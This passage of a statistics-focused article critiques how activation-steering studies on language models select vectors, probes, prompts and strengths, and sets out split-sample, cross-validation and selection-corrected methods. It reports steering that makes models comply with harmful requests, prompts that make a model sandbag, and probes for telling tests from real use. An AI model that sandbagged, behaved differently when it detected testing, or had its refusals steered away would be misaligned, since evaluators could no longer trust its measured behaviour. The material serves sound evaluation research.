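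- It beat random vectors of the same length by at least 1/24.
- It lowered factual accuracy and coherence by no more than 0.05, and lowered them at all in no more than a tenth of responses.
- It raised refusals by no more than two percentage points.

They first applied the rule to four development situations, which they also used to settle the strengths and other design choices. Three ways of computing a vector, two positive strengths, two frameworks and three models gave 36 combinations, of which three passed. They then froze the design and tested the same vectors on eight new situations, drawn in equal proportions from the same sources.

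| Model | Gain on the four development situations | Gain on the eight held-out situations |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo, first vector | 0.09 | −0.07 |
| OLMo, second vector | 0.09 | −0.06 |
| Qwen | 0.10 | −0.02 |

None of the three combinations passed on the new situations, and neither did any other. All three lowered the scores they were meant to raise, so a researcher who stopped at the development set would have wrongly reported three useful vectors.

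The passing gains were only just above the threshold of 0.083, as we would expect if they had passed by luck. Each average covered many responses but only four situations, so one unusual situation could shift it a lot. For comparison, the prompts that named or defined a framework were not picked for their scores, and their selectivity changed by at most 0.08 between the two sets, staying at or above 0.74. A change of that size would hardly affect the conclusion about prompting, but it is nearly as large as the whole gain of the vectors that passed.

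The study's main finding did not depend on this selection. The three vectors had almost no specificity on the development situations either, even though they passed the usefulness rule.

### Six probes out of 480

Researchers select probes in the same way. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) looked for a direction in Llama 3.3 70B that separates test prompts from real use. They computed a difference of means from each of six training datasets at each of the model's 80 layers, which gave 480 probes. For each dataset, they kept the layer with the highest AUROC on part of the Situational Awareness Dataset, a benchmark of what models know about themselves and their circumstances. They reported AUROCs of 0.642 to 0.829 for the six selected probes on that same part of the benchmark, which they also used to choose the classification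 threshold.

Each reported AUROC is therefore the best of 80. Suppose the benchmark had 200 prompts of each kind. A useless probe would have an average AUROC of 0.5 with a standard error of about 0.029, and the best of 80 independent useless probes would average about 0.57. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so the real search had fewer than 80 independent chances at a high score. Picking the best of 80 can't explain an AUROC above 0.8, but it makes the weakest of the six, at 0.642, less impressive.

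Nguyen and colleagues compared one of their best probes, which reached an AUROC of 0.816, with random directions, which reached 0.517. They took the random directions from the layer where the trained probe had performed best, so only the probe benefited from a search across layers. A fairer control would try random directions at all 80 layers and keep the best.

The team also tested the six probes on other datasets of benchmark questions and real user requests, with the threshold unchanged. The probe that had ranked second on the original benchmark generalised best, ahead of the first-ranked probe, which had scored 0.829 and had been trained on data from that benchmark. This wider test changed which probe the researchers used, but the new probe's accuracy on those datasets is again the best of six, so it may also be overstated.

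As in the earlier experiments, directions selected for detection steered poorly. The model answered 58.6% of 1,000 questions about hazardous knowledge correctly, but only 15.6% when a prompt told it to sandbag, or underperform on purpose. Adding the probe directions recovered less than 5% of the lost accuracy at every strength, while telling the model in one sentence that it was in real use recovered 83%.

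The team also tested 15 features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many separate directions, at four strengths each. The best of the 60 combinations recovered 25%, or nearly 11 percentage points of accuracy. With 1,000 questions, the standard error is just over 1 point, so luck in the search is not a plausible explanation. But a feature for Japanese emoticons recovered almost 22%. The search found directions that changed the answers, without showing that they worked by changing whether the model represented the situation as a test.

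### Prompts chosen because steering works on them

Holding out prompts doesn't prevent this overstatement if the researcher selected only kinds of prompt that seemed steerable. Suppose steering raises success by 40 percentage points on half of the target population and does nothing on the other half, so the true gain is 20 points. If a pilot leads the researcher to keep only the first half, the measured gain will be about 40 points on both the tuning prompts and the held-out prompts. The held-out score is accurate for that half but overstates the gain across the target population.

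*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* used a screen of this sort in the trial run described earlier, keeping a set of prompts only if steering's intended effect clearly exceeded its side effects. The final measurements used six sets, covering ambiguous requests, coding, questions about documents, emotional support, creative writing and borderline-harmful requests. The researchers took 16 evenly spaced prompts from each set rather than choosing individual prompts by their results.

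Such a screen makes sense because the prompts have to be able to elicit each behaviour. A researcher can't measure refusal, for example, on prompts that no model would refuse. But the measured effects then apply only to the kind of prompt that passes the screen. To estimate the average effect in ordinary use, a researcher would also have to know how often such prompts come up.

The screen rejects prompts on which steering has large side effects compared with its intended effect, so it probably makes steering look more precise than it is. It probably also makes side effects look less common, so the study's main finding, that 33% to 50% of the tested pairs of behaviours had a significant side effect, may be an underestimate. This is an inference from the screening rule, since the study's results all come from prompt sets that passed it.

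Scoring rules can also select prompts. Bodin and colleagues counted only prompts on which the unsteered model did not already give the target response. When they steered Tülu 3 8B towards refusing harmless requests, this rule excluded 46% of the prompts in the OR-Bench benchmark and 16% of those in XSTest. The rule makes sense for measuring whether steering can change a response, but it can't be used to detect whether steering spoils responses that were already as intended, which Im and Li found to be common for some behaviours.

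### Behaviours that would not steer

The side-effects study computed a direction for each of 67 behaviours. It kept a direction for its analysis of side effects only if steering significantly changed the behaviour's own score as intended in at least one of the six sets of prompts, and did not significantly change it the opposite way in any set.

| Model | Behaviours retained as steerable | Share of the 67 |
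|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 52 | 78% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 52 | 78% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 47 | 70% |

If the 15 behaviours dropped from Gemma 3 4B had an average effect of zero, the average over the 52 retained behaviours would be 1.29 times the average over all 67. For Qwen, the ratio would be 1.43. If the dropped behaviours had a negative average effect, the ratios would be larger. Testing the retained behaviours on new prompts would not remove this overstatement. By contrast, Braun's averages over 36 datasets included the least steerable ones.

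A significance test also tends to retain behaviours whose effects were overestimated by chance. Suppose a behaviour's true effect is one standard error, and its estimate must exceed two to pass. Estimates that pass then average about 2.5 standard errors. If the true effect is four standard errors, the estimate almost always passes and averages 4.06 when it does, so the test barely inflates it. Measuring the retained behaviours again on new prompts removes this part of the overstatement.

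This doesn't undermine the study's purpose, which was to predict the side effects of directions that work. Behaviours that failed also stayed in the analysis as possible targets of side effects. But the results don't show how well steering works for an arbitrary behaviour. The share of behaviours retained is a better measure of that, although it is generous, since a behaviour was retained if even one of its six sets of prompts succeeded.

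A second exclusion in the study shows how dropping behaviours can change a ranking. The researchers trained probes on unsteered text and used them to forecast which behaviours a new direction would strengthen or weaken. Their main results covered only the 37 to 46 behaviours per model that the probes could detect reliably, but they repeated the analysis with all 67. The table gives the average rank correlation between forecast and measured effects, both for the probes and for a simple alternative that predicts each behaviour's average response to other directions.

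| Model | Retained behaviours: forecast | Retained behaviours: simple average | All 67: forecast | All 67: simple average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.354 | 0.262 | 0.221 | 0.257 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.393 | 0.191 | 0.299 | 0.211 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.352 | 0.150 | 0.267 | 0.147 |

In Gemma 3 12B and Qwen, restoring the dropped behaviours lowered the forecast's score but left it above the simple average. In Gemma 3 4B, the forecast fell below the simple average. Tuning may account for part of that fall, because a version of the forecast with a fixed setting scored only 0.269 on the retained behaviours, though this was still slightly above the simple average. The exclusion rule removed the harder cases, but it did not select for lucky forecasts, because it used no steering results.

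### Success at any strength

The success rates Bodin and colleagues reported are any-strength scores that count only readable responses. They tried every whole-number steering strength up to 12 to make the model comply with harmful requests, and up to 8 to make it refuse harmless ones. Each harmful request therefore had 12 chances to succeed.

Suppose that one prompt responds only at strength 4, another only at 6 and a third only at 8. The any-strength score is 100%, but no single strength works on more than a third of the prompts. In general,

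average over x of max over α of s(x, α) ≥ max over α of average over x of s(x, α)

where s(x, α) is the score on prompt x at strength α. The left side is the any-strength score, and the right side is the success rate of the best single strength. More prompts don't close this gap. It reflects real differences between prompts as well as luck, and someone who deploys the vector would have to know the right strength for each prompt to achieve the higher figure.

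The table compares the two kinds of score for Tülu on harmful requests, averaged over the HarmBench and StrongREJECT benchmarks. The single-strength column gives the share of all requests the model complied with at strength 6, where at most 3% of responses were unreadable.

| Source of the vector | Strength 6 | Any strength |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix | 0.77 | 0.990 |
| WildJailbreak | 0.73 | 0.919 |
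| CoCoNot, examples left out of training | 0.61 | 0.862 |
| CoCoNot, in Tülu's training data | 0.55 | 0.852 |
| Do-Not-Answer | 0.27 | 0.460 |
| Random direction | 0.02 | 0.117 |

The vectors rank in the same order in both columns, so for this comparison the any-strength rule raised the scores without changing the conclusion. It did narrow the gaps among the better vectors. WildGuardMix led the CoCoNot training data by 0.22 at strength 6 but by only 0.14 under the any-strength rule.

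Even the random direction had an any-strength score above zero. At strength 6, the model complied with 2% of the requests, the same rate as without steering. But with 12 chances per request, the random direction succeeded on 11.7% of the requests that the unsteered model had not complied with. On the study's overall score, which also includes refusals of harmless requests, it reached 0.182 in Tülu and 0.083 in Llama. A vector's any-strength score is therefore more informative when compared with the score of a random direction tested at the same strengths.

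A high refusal rate under strong steering can also hide a loss of readability. With the WildGuardMix vector, Tülu refused 56% of ordinary requests from the Alpaca dataset at strength 4, and all of its responses were readable. At strength 6 it refused 99%, but 39% of its responses had broken down, so at most 61% were readable refusals. The any-strength score for the same vector and dataset was 97%.

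## How to measure the success of an adaptively chosen direction

A researcher can avoid most of these overstatements by deciding in advance which prompts to use for building the vector, which for choosing its settings and which for testing the result. The example below uses 600 prompts and invented results to show how to do this, again with the aim of steering a model towards flattery.

### Splitting 600 prompts

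1. State the target population. Here 70% of prompts ask about users' own work, 20% contain a false statement and 10% come from users who are upset.
2. Put prompts that share a topic or a template into the same block, so that near-copies stay together. Suppose this gives 60 blocks of ten prompts.
3. Assign whole blocks at random within each kind of prompt: 30 blocks for construction, 10 for selection and 20 for the final test. The construction and selection sets follow the target shares. The test set has 8 blocks about users' work, 8 with false statements and 4 from upset users, so that it can measure the rarer kinds.
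4. Build candidate vectors from the construction prompts, and compare layers and strengths on the selection prompts.
5. Freeze one vector, one layer and one strength. Write them down with the judge, the scoring rule and any exclusions.
6. Run the frozen setting and the unsteered model on the test prompts once.

The researcher has to plan for Step 2 when choosing which topics to combine with which templates. If every topic had been combined with every template, shared topics and templates would link all 600 prompts, and any split would put some prompts with the same topic or template in different sets. Step 6 takes discipline, because changing the strength after a poor result and testing again would turn the test set into a second selection set.

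Xu and Sun followed a similar procedure. They built their vectors from 64 separate situations and used a fixed rule to pick the eight held-out situations before they had any steering results on them. They posed each situation twice, once with the instruction before it and once with the instruction after it, but counted the two versions as one observation because they are not independent. They also wrote down their predictions before repeating the main test on two further panels of situations.

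### A matched random-prompt control

Suppose an adaptive rule picks 100 of the 300 construction prompts. To find out whether the rule helped, the researcher also builds a vector from 100 prompts drawn at random from the same 300, and searches the same layers and strengths on the same selection prompts. The table gives each vector's gain on the final test, which is the rise in the share of flattering answers.

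| Prompts used for the vector | Layer and strength | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Fixed before the study | 0.15 |
| Random | Best of 20 on the selection prompts | 0.24 |
| Adaptively chosen | Best of 20 on the selection prompts | 0.27 |

Searching added 0.09 and choosing the prompts added 0.03. Without the middle row, the researcher might have credited the adaptive rule with the whole difference of 0.12. If the rule used trial runs of steering, the random vector should get the same number of extra trials.

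Even the difference of 0.03 between the two tuned vectors may be due to chance. If they give different results on 15% of the 200 test prompts, the difference has a standard error of about 0.027. Detecting a true difference of 0.03 with 80% probability would take about 1,300 independent prompts.

One random set can also be unusually good or bad, so it is better to draw several, as Bodin and colleagues did. The search needs 20 × 100 = 2,000 steered answers per vector. At the speed Robertson and colleagues reported for Gemma 3 27B, one adaptive vector and ten random ones would take about 16 hours.

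### Testing the procedure instead of one vector

The split above tests one vector. A researcher who wants to recommend a way of choosing prompts needs to know how well it works on average, over the many vectors it might produce. Nested cross-validation estimates this:

1. Set aside 12 of the 60 blocks.
2. Run the whole procedure on the other 48, including the choice of prompts and an inner split for choosing the layer and strength.
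3. Test the frozen result on the 12 blocks.
4. Repeat with the next 12 until every block has served as a test, and average the five scores.

In nested cross-validation, an inner loop tunes the classifier and an outer loop estimates its error. Varma and Simon (2006) tested this scheme in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, including on classifiers trained on data with no real difference between the classes. *Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models* traces the idea to an earlier proposal by Stone and warns against reporting the error from the tuning step as the final result.

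The five runs may choose five different layers. If their gains are 0.31, 0.28, 0.05, 0.30 and 0.26, the average of 0.24 describes the procedure fairly, but a researcher who deploys the third vector will get 0.05. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021) proved in *Cross-validation* that, for ordinary least squares with Gaussian noise, the cross-validation estimate is statistically independent of the fitted model's error, given the inputs. The theorem does not cover steering vectors, but it is a reason not to treat the average as a test of the final vector.

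Ordinary confidence intervals can also be too narrow, because each prompt helps to build some vectors and to test another. In an example by Bates and colleagues with 90 observations and 1,000 features, ordinary 90% intervals missed the true error 31% of the time and would have had to be about 1.6 times as wide to cover it 90% of the time. Bates and colleagues propose a method to correct the width. They call it nested cross-validation, which is also the name of Varma and Simon's scheme for removing the bias from tuning.

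Researchers can also redraw the split at random several times. *Estimating misclassification error* reports a consensus that cross-validation should be repeated 10 to 30 times to account for the variation between runs. Repetition averages out the variation between splits, but it adds no new prompts. In the held-out check by Ye and colleagues, the intervals reflect variation across five splits, the targets and the questions. The intervals don't measure how much the gains would change if each vector were built from a new set of 16 source prompts.

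### Confidence intervals for a winner

If the researcher has no fresh prompts left, a statistical correction can sometimes replace them. Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2018), in *Inference on Winners*, start from the fact that the winner had to beat the runner-up. If the candidates' errors are independent, the winning score x is a draw from a normal distribution cut off below at the runner-up's score l. Let σ be the standard error of x and let Φ̄ be the upper tail of the standard normal distribution. The method solves

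Φ̄((x − μ)/σ) / Φ̄((l − μ)/σ) = q

for the true success rate μ. Setting q to 0.5 gives an estimate that is equally likely to be too high or too low, and setting it to 0.025 and 0.975 gives the ends of a 95% interval.

Suppose that the best of 20 settings has a success rate of 0.40 on 100 selection prompts, with σ = 0.05. The ordinary interval is 0.30 to 0.50, whatever the other settings scored. The corrected results depend on the runner-up:

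| Runner-up's score | Corrected estimate | Conditional interval | Hybrid interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.30 to 0.50 | 0.30 to 0.50 |
| 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.20 to 0.50 | 0.23 to 0.50 |
| 0.39 | 0.24 | −0.52 to 0.47 | 0.22 to 0.48 |

When one candidate wins clearly, no correction is needed. After a near-tie, the conditional interval is useless because it includes negative success rates, which are impossible. The hybrid method avoids this by first computing a wide interval that allows for all 20 candidates, here at the 99.5% level, and then applying the conditional method within it. The simpler projection interval allows for all 20 candidates at the 95% level and gives 0.25 to 0.55 in every row.

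These figures assume independent errors, but steering candidates are usually tested on the same questions, so their errors are correlated. With a correlation of ρ and equal standard errors, the cut-off moves from l to (l − ρx)/(1 − ρ). For ρ = 0.8 and a runner-up at 0.39, the cut-off is (0.39 − 0.32)/0.2 = 0.35, and the corrected estimate is 0.38. Ignoring the correlation would give 0.24, which is far too low.

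The conditional interval has the right coverage whichever candidate wins, but the projection and hybrid intervals guarantee coverage only on average over possible winners. In *Inference conditional on selection*, Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026) show why this matters with a simulation in which one candidate was better than the rest. Projection-type intervals with a nominal level of 90% covered the winner's true value 98% of the time overall, but only 81% of the time when an inferior candidate won. Ordinary intervals never covered it in those cases. *Valuing Winners* (2026) found the hybrid intervals too wide in simulations and proposed an adaptive alternative.

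All these methods assume that the scores are roughly normal, that the researcher knows their covariance or can estimate it well, and that the researcher selects the highest score from a recorded list. A researcher who discarded some vectors after reading a few outputs cannot write down the selection rule. The adaptive search by Robertson and colleagues would need a more complicated correction, because earlier scores determine which settings are added to the list.

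### Reusing a test set

Reusing a test set after seeing a result can be misleading. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples with random labels, so no classifier could be more than 50% accurate on new data. They then used both sets to choose 500 of 10,000 features, and the resulting classifier scored over 63% on the holdout set.

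Their remedy, an algorithm called Thresholdout, limits what the researcher learns from the holdout set. Applied to steering, it would compare a setting's average score on the selection prompts with its average on the holdout prompts. If the two differ by less than a threshold, which has random noise added to it, the algorithm returns the selection average. Otherwise it returns the holdout average, also with random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget. It stops returning scores when the budget reaches zero.

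The guarantee requires independent prompts, scores between 0 and 1, and far more prompts than steering studies have. Suppose a researcher wants to check 20 settings, with a budget of one and a 95% chance that every answer is within 0.1 of the truth. The theorem by Dwork and colleagues then requires about 1.1 million holdout prompts. They say that the constants in the proof are not meant for direct use, and smaller values prevented overfitting in their experiment, but a researcher with 200 test prompts can't cite the theorem as a guarantee. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) also notes that the number of bad hypotheses the method can handle grows only with the square of the size of the holdout set.

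A stricter rule works with small samples. The researcher learns only whether a frozen vector passes a significance test on the test set, and stops at the first pass. After a failure, the researcher may revise the vector and test again. Only one sequence of results, four failures in a row, can lead to a fifth attempt, so the chance of a false pass over five attempts is at most the sum of the five separate chances. Testing at the 1% level each time keeps that total to at most 5%. This is a simple case of the argument behind SparseValidate, another method by Dwork and colleagues. The bound holds only if the researcher sees no scores or outputs from the failed attempts.

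### Counting the tests

When a study reports several significance tests, some may be significant by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests, m. Holm's version compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1) and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. Both keep the chance of any false positive to at most 5%, provided m includes tests of the vectors the researcher tried and abandoned.

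Xu and Sun used Holm's method to adjust for testing six combinations of estimation method and strength in each model. With eight situations, the smallest p-value their exact test can give is 1/256, or 0.0039. That is below Holm's first threshold for six tests, 0.0083, but with 13 or more tests the first threshold would be below 0.0039 and no vector could pass, however well it worked. Their claim that no combination reached the useful margin needed no adjustment because it required all six tests to succeed.

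With thousands of tests, researchers often tolerate a few false positives. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values from m tests, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most 0.05k/m, and counts the k smallest as significant. Under independence, and some forms of dependence, this limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results to 5%. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* applied the procedure to every pair of a steered behaviour and another measured behaviour, up to 3,432 pairs for Gemma 3 4B.

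Keeping only significant results inflates effect sizes, and adjusting p-values does not correct this. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* also computed all its effects separately on each half of the prompts, and the rank correlation between the halves was 0.73 to 0.86. This is good evidence that the pattern is real, but the largest effects may still be exaggerated. *Locally Simultaneous Inference* (2022) treats constructing valid intervals for every effect above a threshold as a separate task, called the file-drawer problem.

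### Results for an uneven population

The overall gain in the example is 0.27, but the gain differs greatly between kinds of prompt. The researcher compares the steered and unsteered answers to each test prompt and counts how many changed from candid to flattering and how many from flattering to candid.

| Kind of prompt | Target share | Test prompts | Became flattering | Became candid | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
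| Users' own work | 70% | 80 | 45% | 5% | 0.40 |
| False statement | 20% | 80 | 20% | 15% | 0.05 |
| Upset user | 10% | 40 | 10% | 30% | −0.20 |

The plain average over the 200 test prompts is 0.14. Weighting each kind by its share of the target population, as with the importance weights described earlier, gives

0.7 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.1 × (−0.20) = 0.27

After weighting, 9.5% of prompts moved the wrong way. A report should give the whole table, because a reader whose users are mostly upset would reach the opposite conclusion about the vector.

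If the 200 prompts were independent, the weighted gain would have a standard error of 0.048, but prompts in the same block usually behave alike. If their results correlate at 0.1, the variance is multiplied by 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, and the standard error rises to 0.067. The researcher should therefore compute the standard error from block averages. When the model samples its answers at random, some answers would change even without steering, so a second unsteered run shows how many of the wrong-way changes are noise.

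The measure of success also needs an explicit rule for unreadable text. Ye and colleagues, for example, require a successful answer to be readable. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* measured the range of strengths at which text stayed readable for each behaviour, and steered only within that range. A researcher who sets such a range on the selection prompts should still report the share of unreadable answers on the test prompts, where text may become unreadable at a lower strength.

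### Does splitting waste scarce prompts?

The test set uses a third of the budget on prompts that could have improved the vector, but the loss is often small. With the noise-to-signal ratio of 31 used earlier, a vector from 300 random pairs has an expected cosine of about 0.95 with the population direction, and adding the 200 test prompts would raise it to 0.97.

Splitting also makes the final estimate less precise. Andrews and colleagues show that ordinary sample splitting is inefficient, because it discards information in the selection prompts that could still improve the estimate. In the example, the best possible correction could use the 100 selection prompts as well as the 200 test prompts, so intervals from the test prompts alone are at most about 22% wider than intervals from that correction. Data carving recovers some of the lost precision by selecting on one part of the data and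 then estimating from all of it, with a correction for the selection. Neufeld and colleagues describe it as more powerful than splitting, but computationally difficult and without readily available software. They also point out that splitting remains valid after any exploration of the selection data, recorded or not. Steering researchers often choose settings partly by reading outputs, so this validity is usually worth more to them than a slightly narrower interval.

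The objection is stronger when there are only 60 prompts. A test on 20 of them has a standard error of about 0.1, which is too large for the test to be much use. Nested cross-validation is then better, as long as the researcher claims only that the procedure works.

### Fresh prompts from old templates

Keeping blocks together ensures that the test templates are new, but the same person or model may have written all 60 blocks. The result would then be accurate for that writer's prompts, which may differ from what users type. Reweighting can't correct for kinds of prompts that are missing from the blocks.

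The remedy is to take some of the test prompts from another source, such as real user requests, and report those results separately. Xu and Sun's extra panels came from the same two benchmarks as the first, so they are weak evidence about the dilemmas that users would describe in their own words. They do make it much less likely that the main result was due to the chance selection of eight situations.

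### When one judge selects and tests

A judge's errors, which new prompts don't correct, can lead a search to pick the worse of two vectors. Suppose that a judge model recognises 90% of flattering answers and also mislabels some candid ones as flattering. Two vectors differ in how often they produce enthusiastic but candid answers, which confuse the judge:

| Vector | True flattery rate | Candid answers judged flattering | Measured rate |
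|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.30 | 20% | 0.41 |
| Second | 0.25 | 40% | 0.53 |

The search picks the second vector, and the same judge gives it about 0.53 again on the final test. A confidence interval around that figure would be valid for what the judge measures, but wrong as an estimate of flattery.

A judge's overall agreement rate with independent labels doesn't show whether its errors favour one vector over another. Ye and colleagues' judge, for example, agreed with such labels on 87% of a sample of outputs, ranging from 82% to 92% depending on the type of target. The annotators did not know which method had produced each output, which is good practice. Xu and Sun tested their judge more directly by altering responses. It gave no credit for merely naming a framework or for applying one to a different situation, and padding a response barely changed its score.

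A second judge from another model family can reveal errors that only the first one makes. In OLMo and Qwen, Xu and Sun's two judges disagreed about whether the vectors raised or lowered the utilitarian score, but both found that the Kantian and utilitarian vectors changed it by similar amounts. The finding about specificity therefore holds with either judge, but the direction of the change depends on which one is used. Two judges may still both favour enthusiastic text.

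For the final test, the researcher should have people label a random sample of the answers without knowing which were steered. The researcher can then correct the judge's average score on all the test answers by subtracting its average error on that sample. The sample has to include answers steered with the frozen vector, because the judge's error rate may be quite different on unsteered text or on another vector's output.
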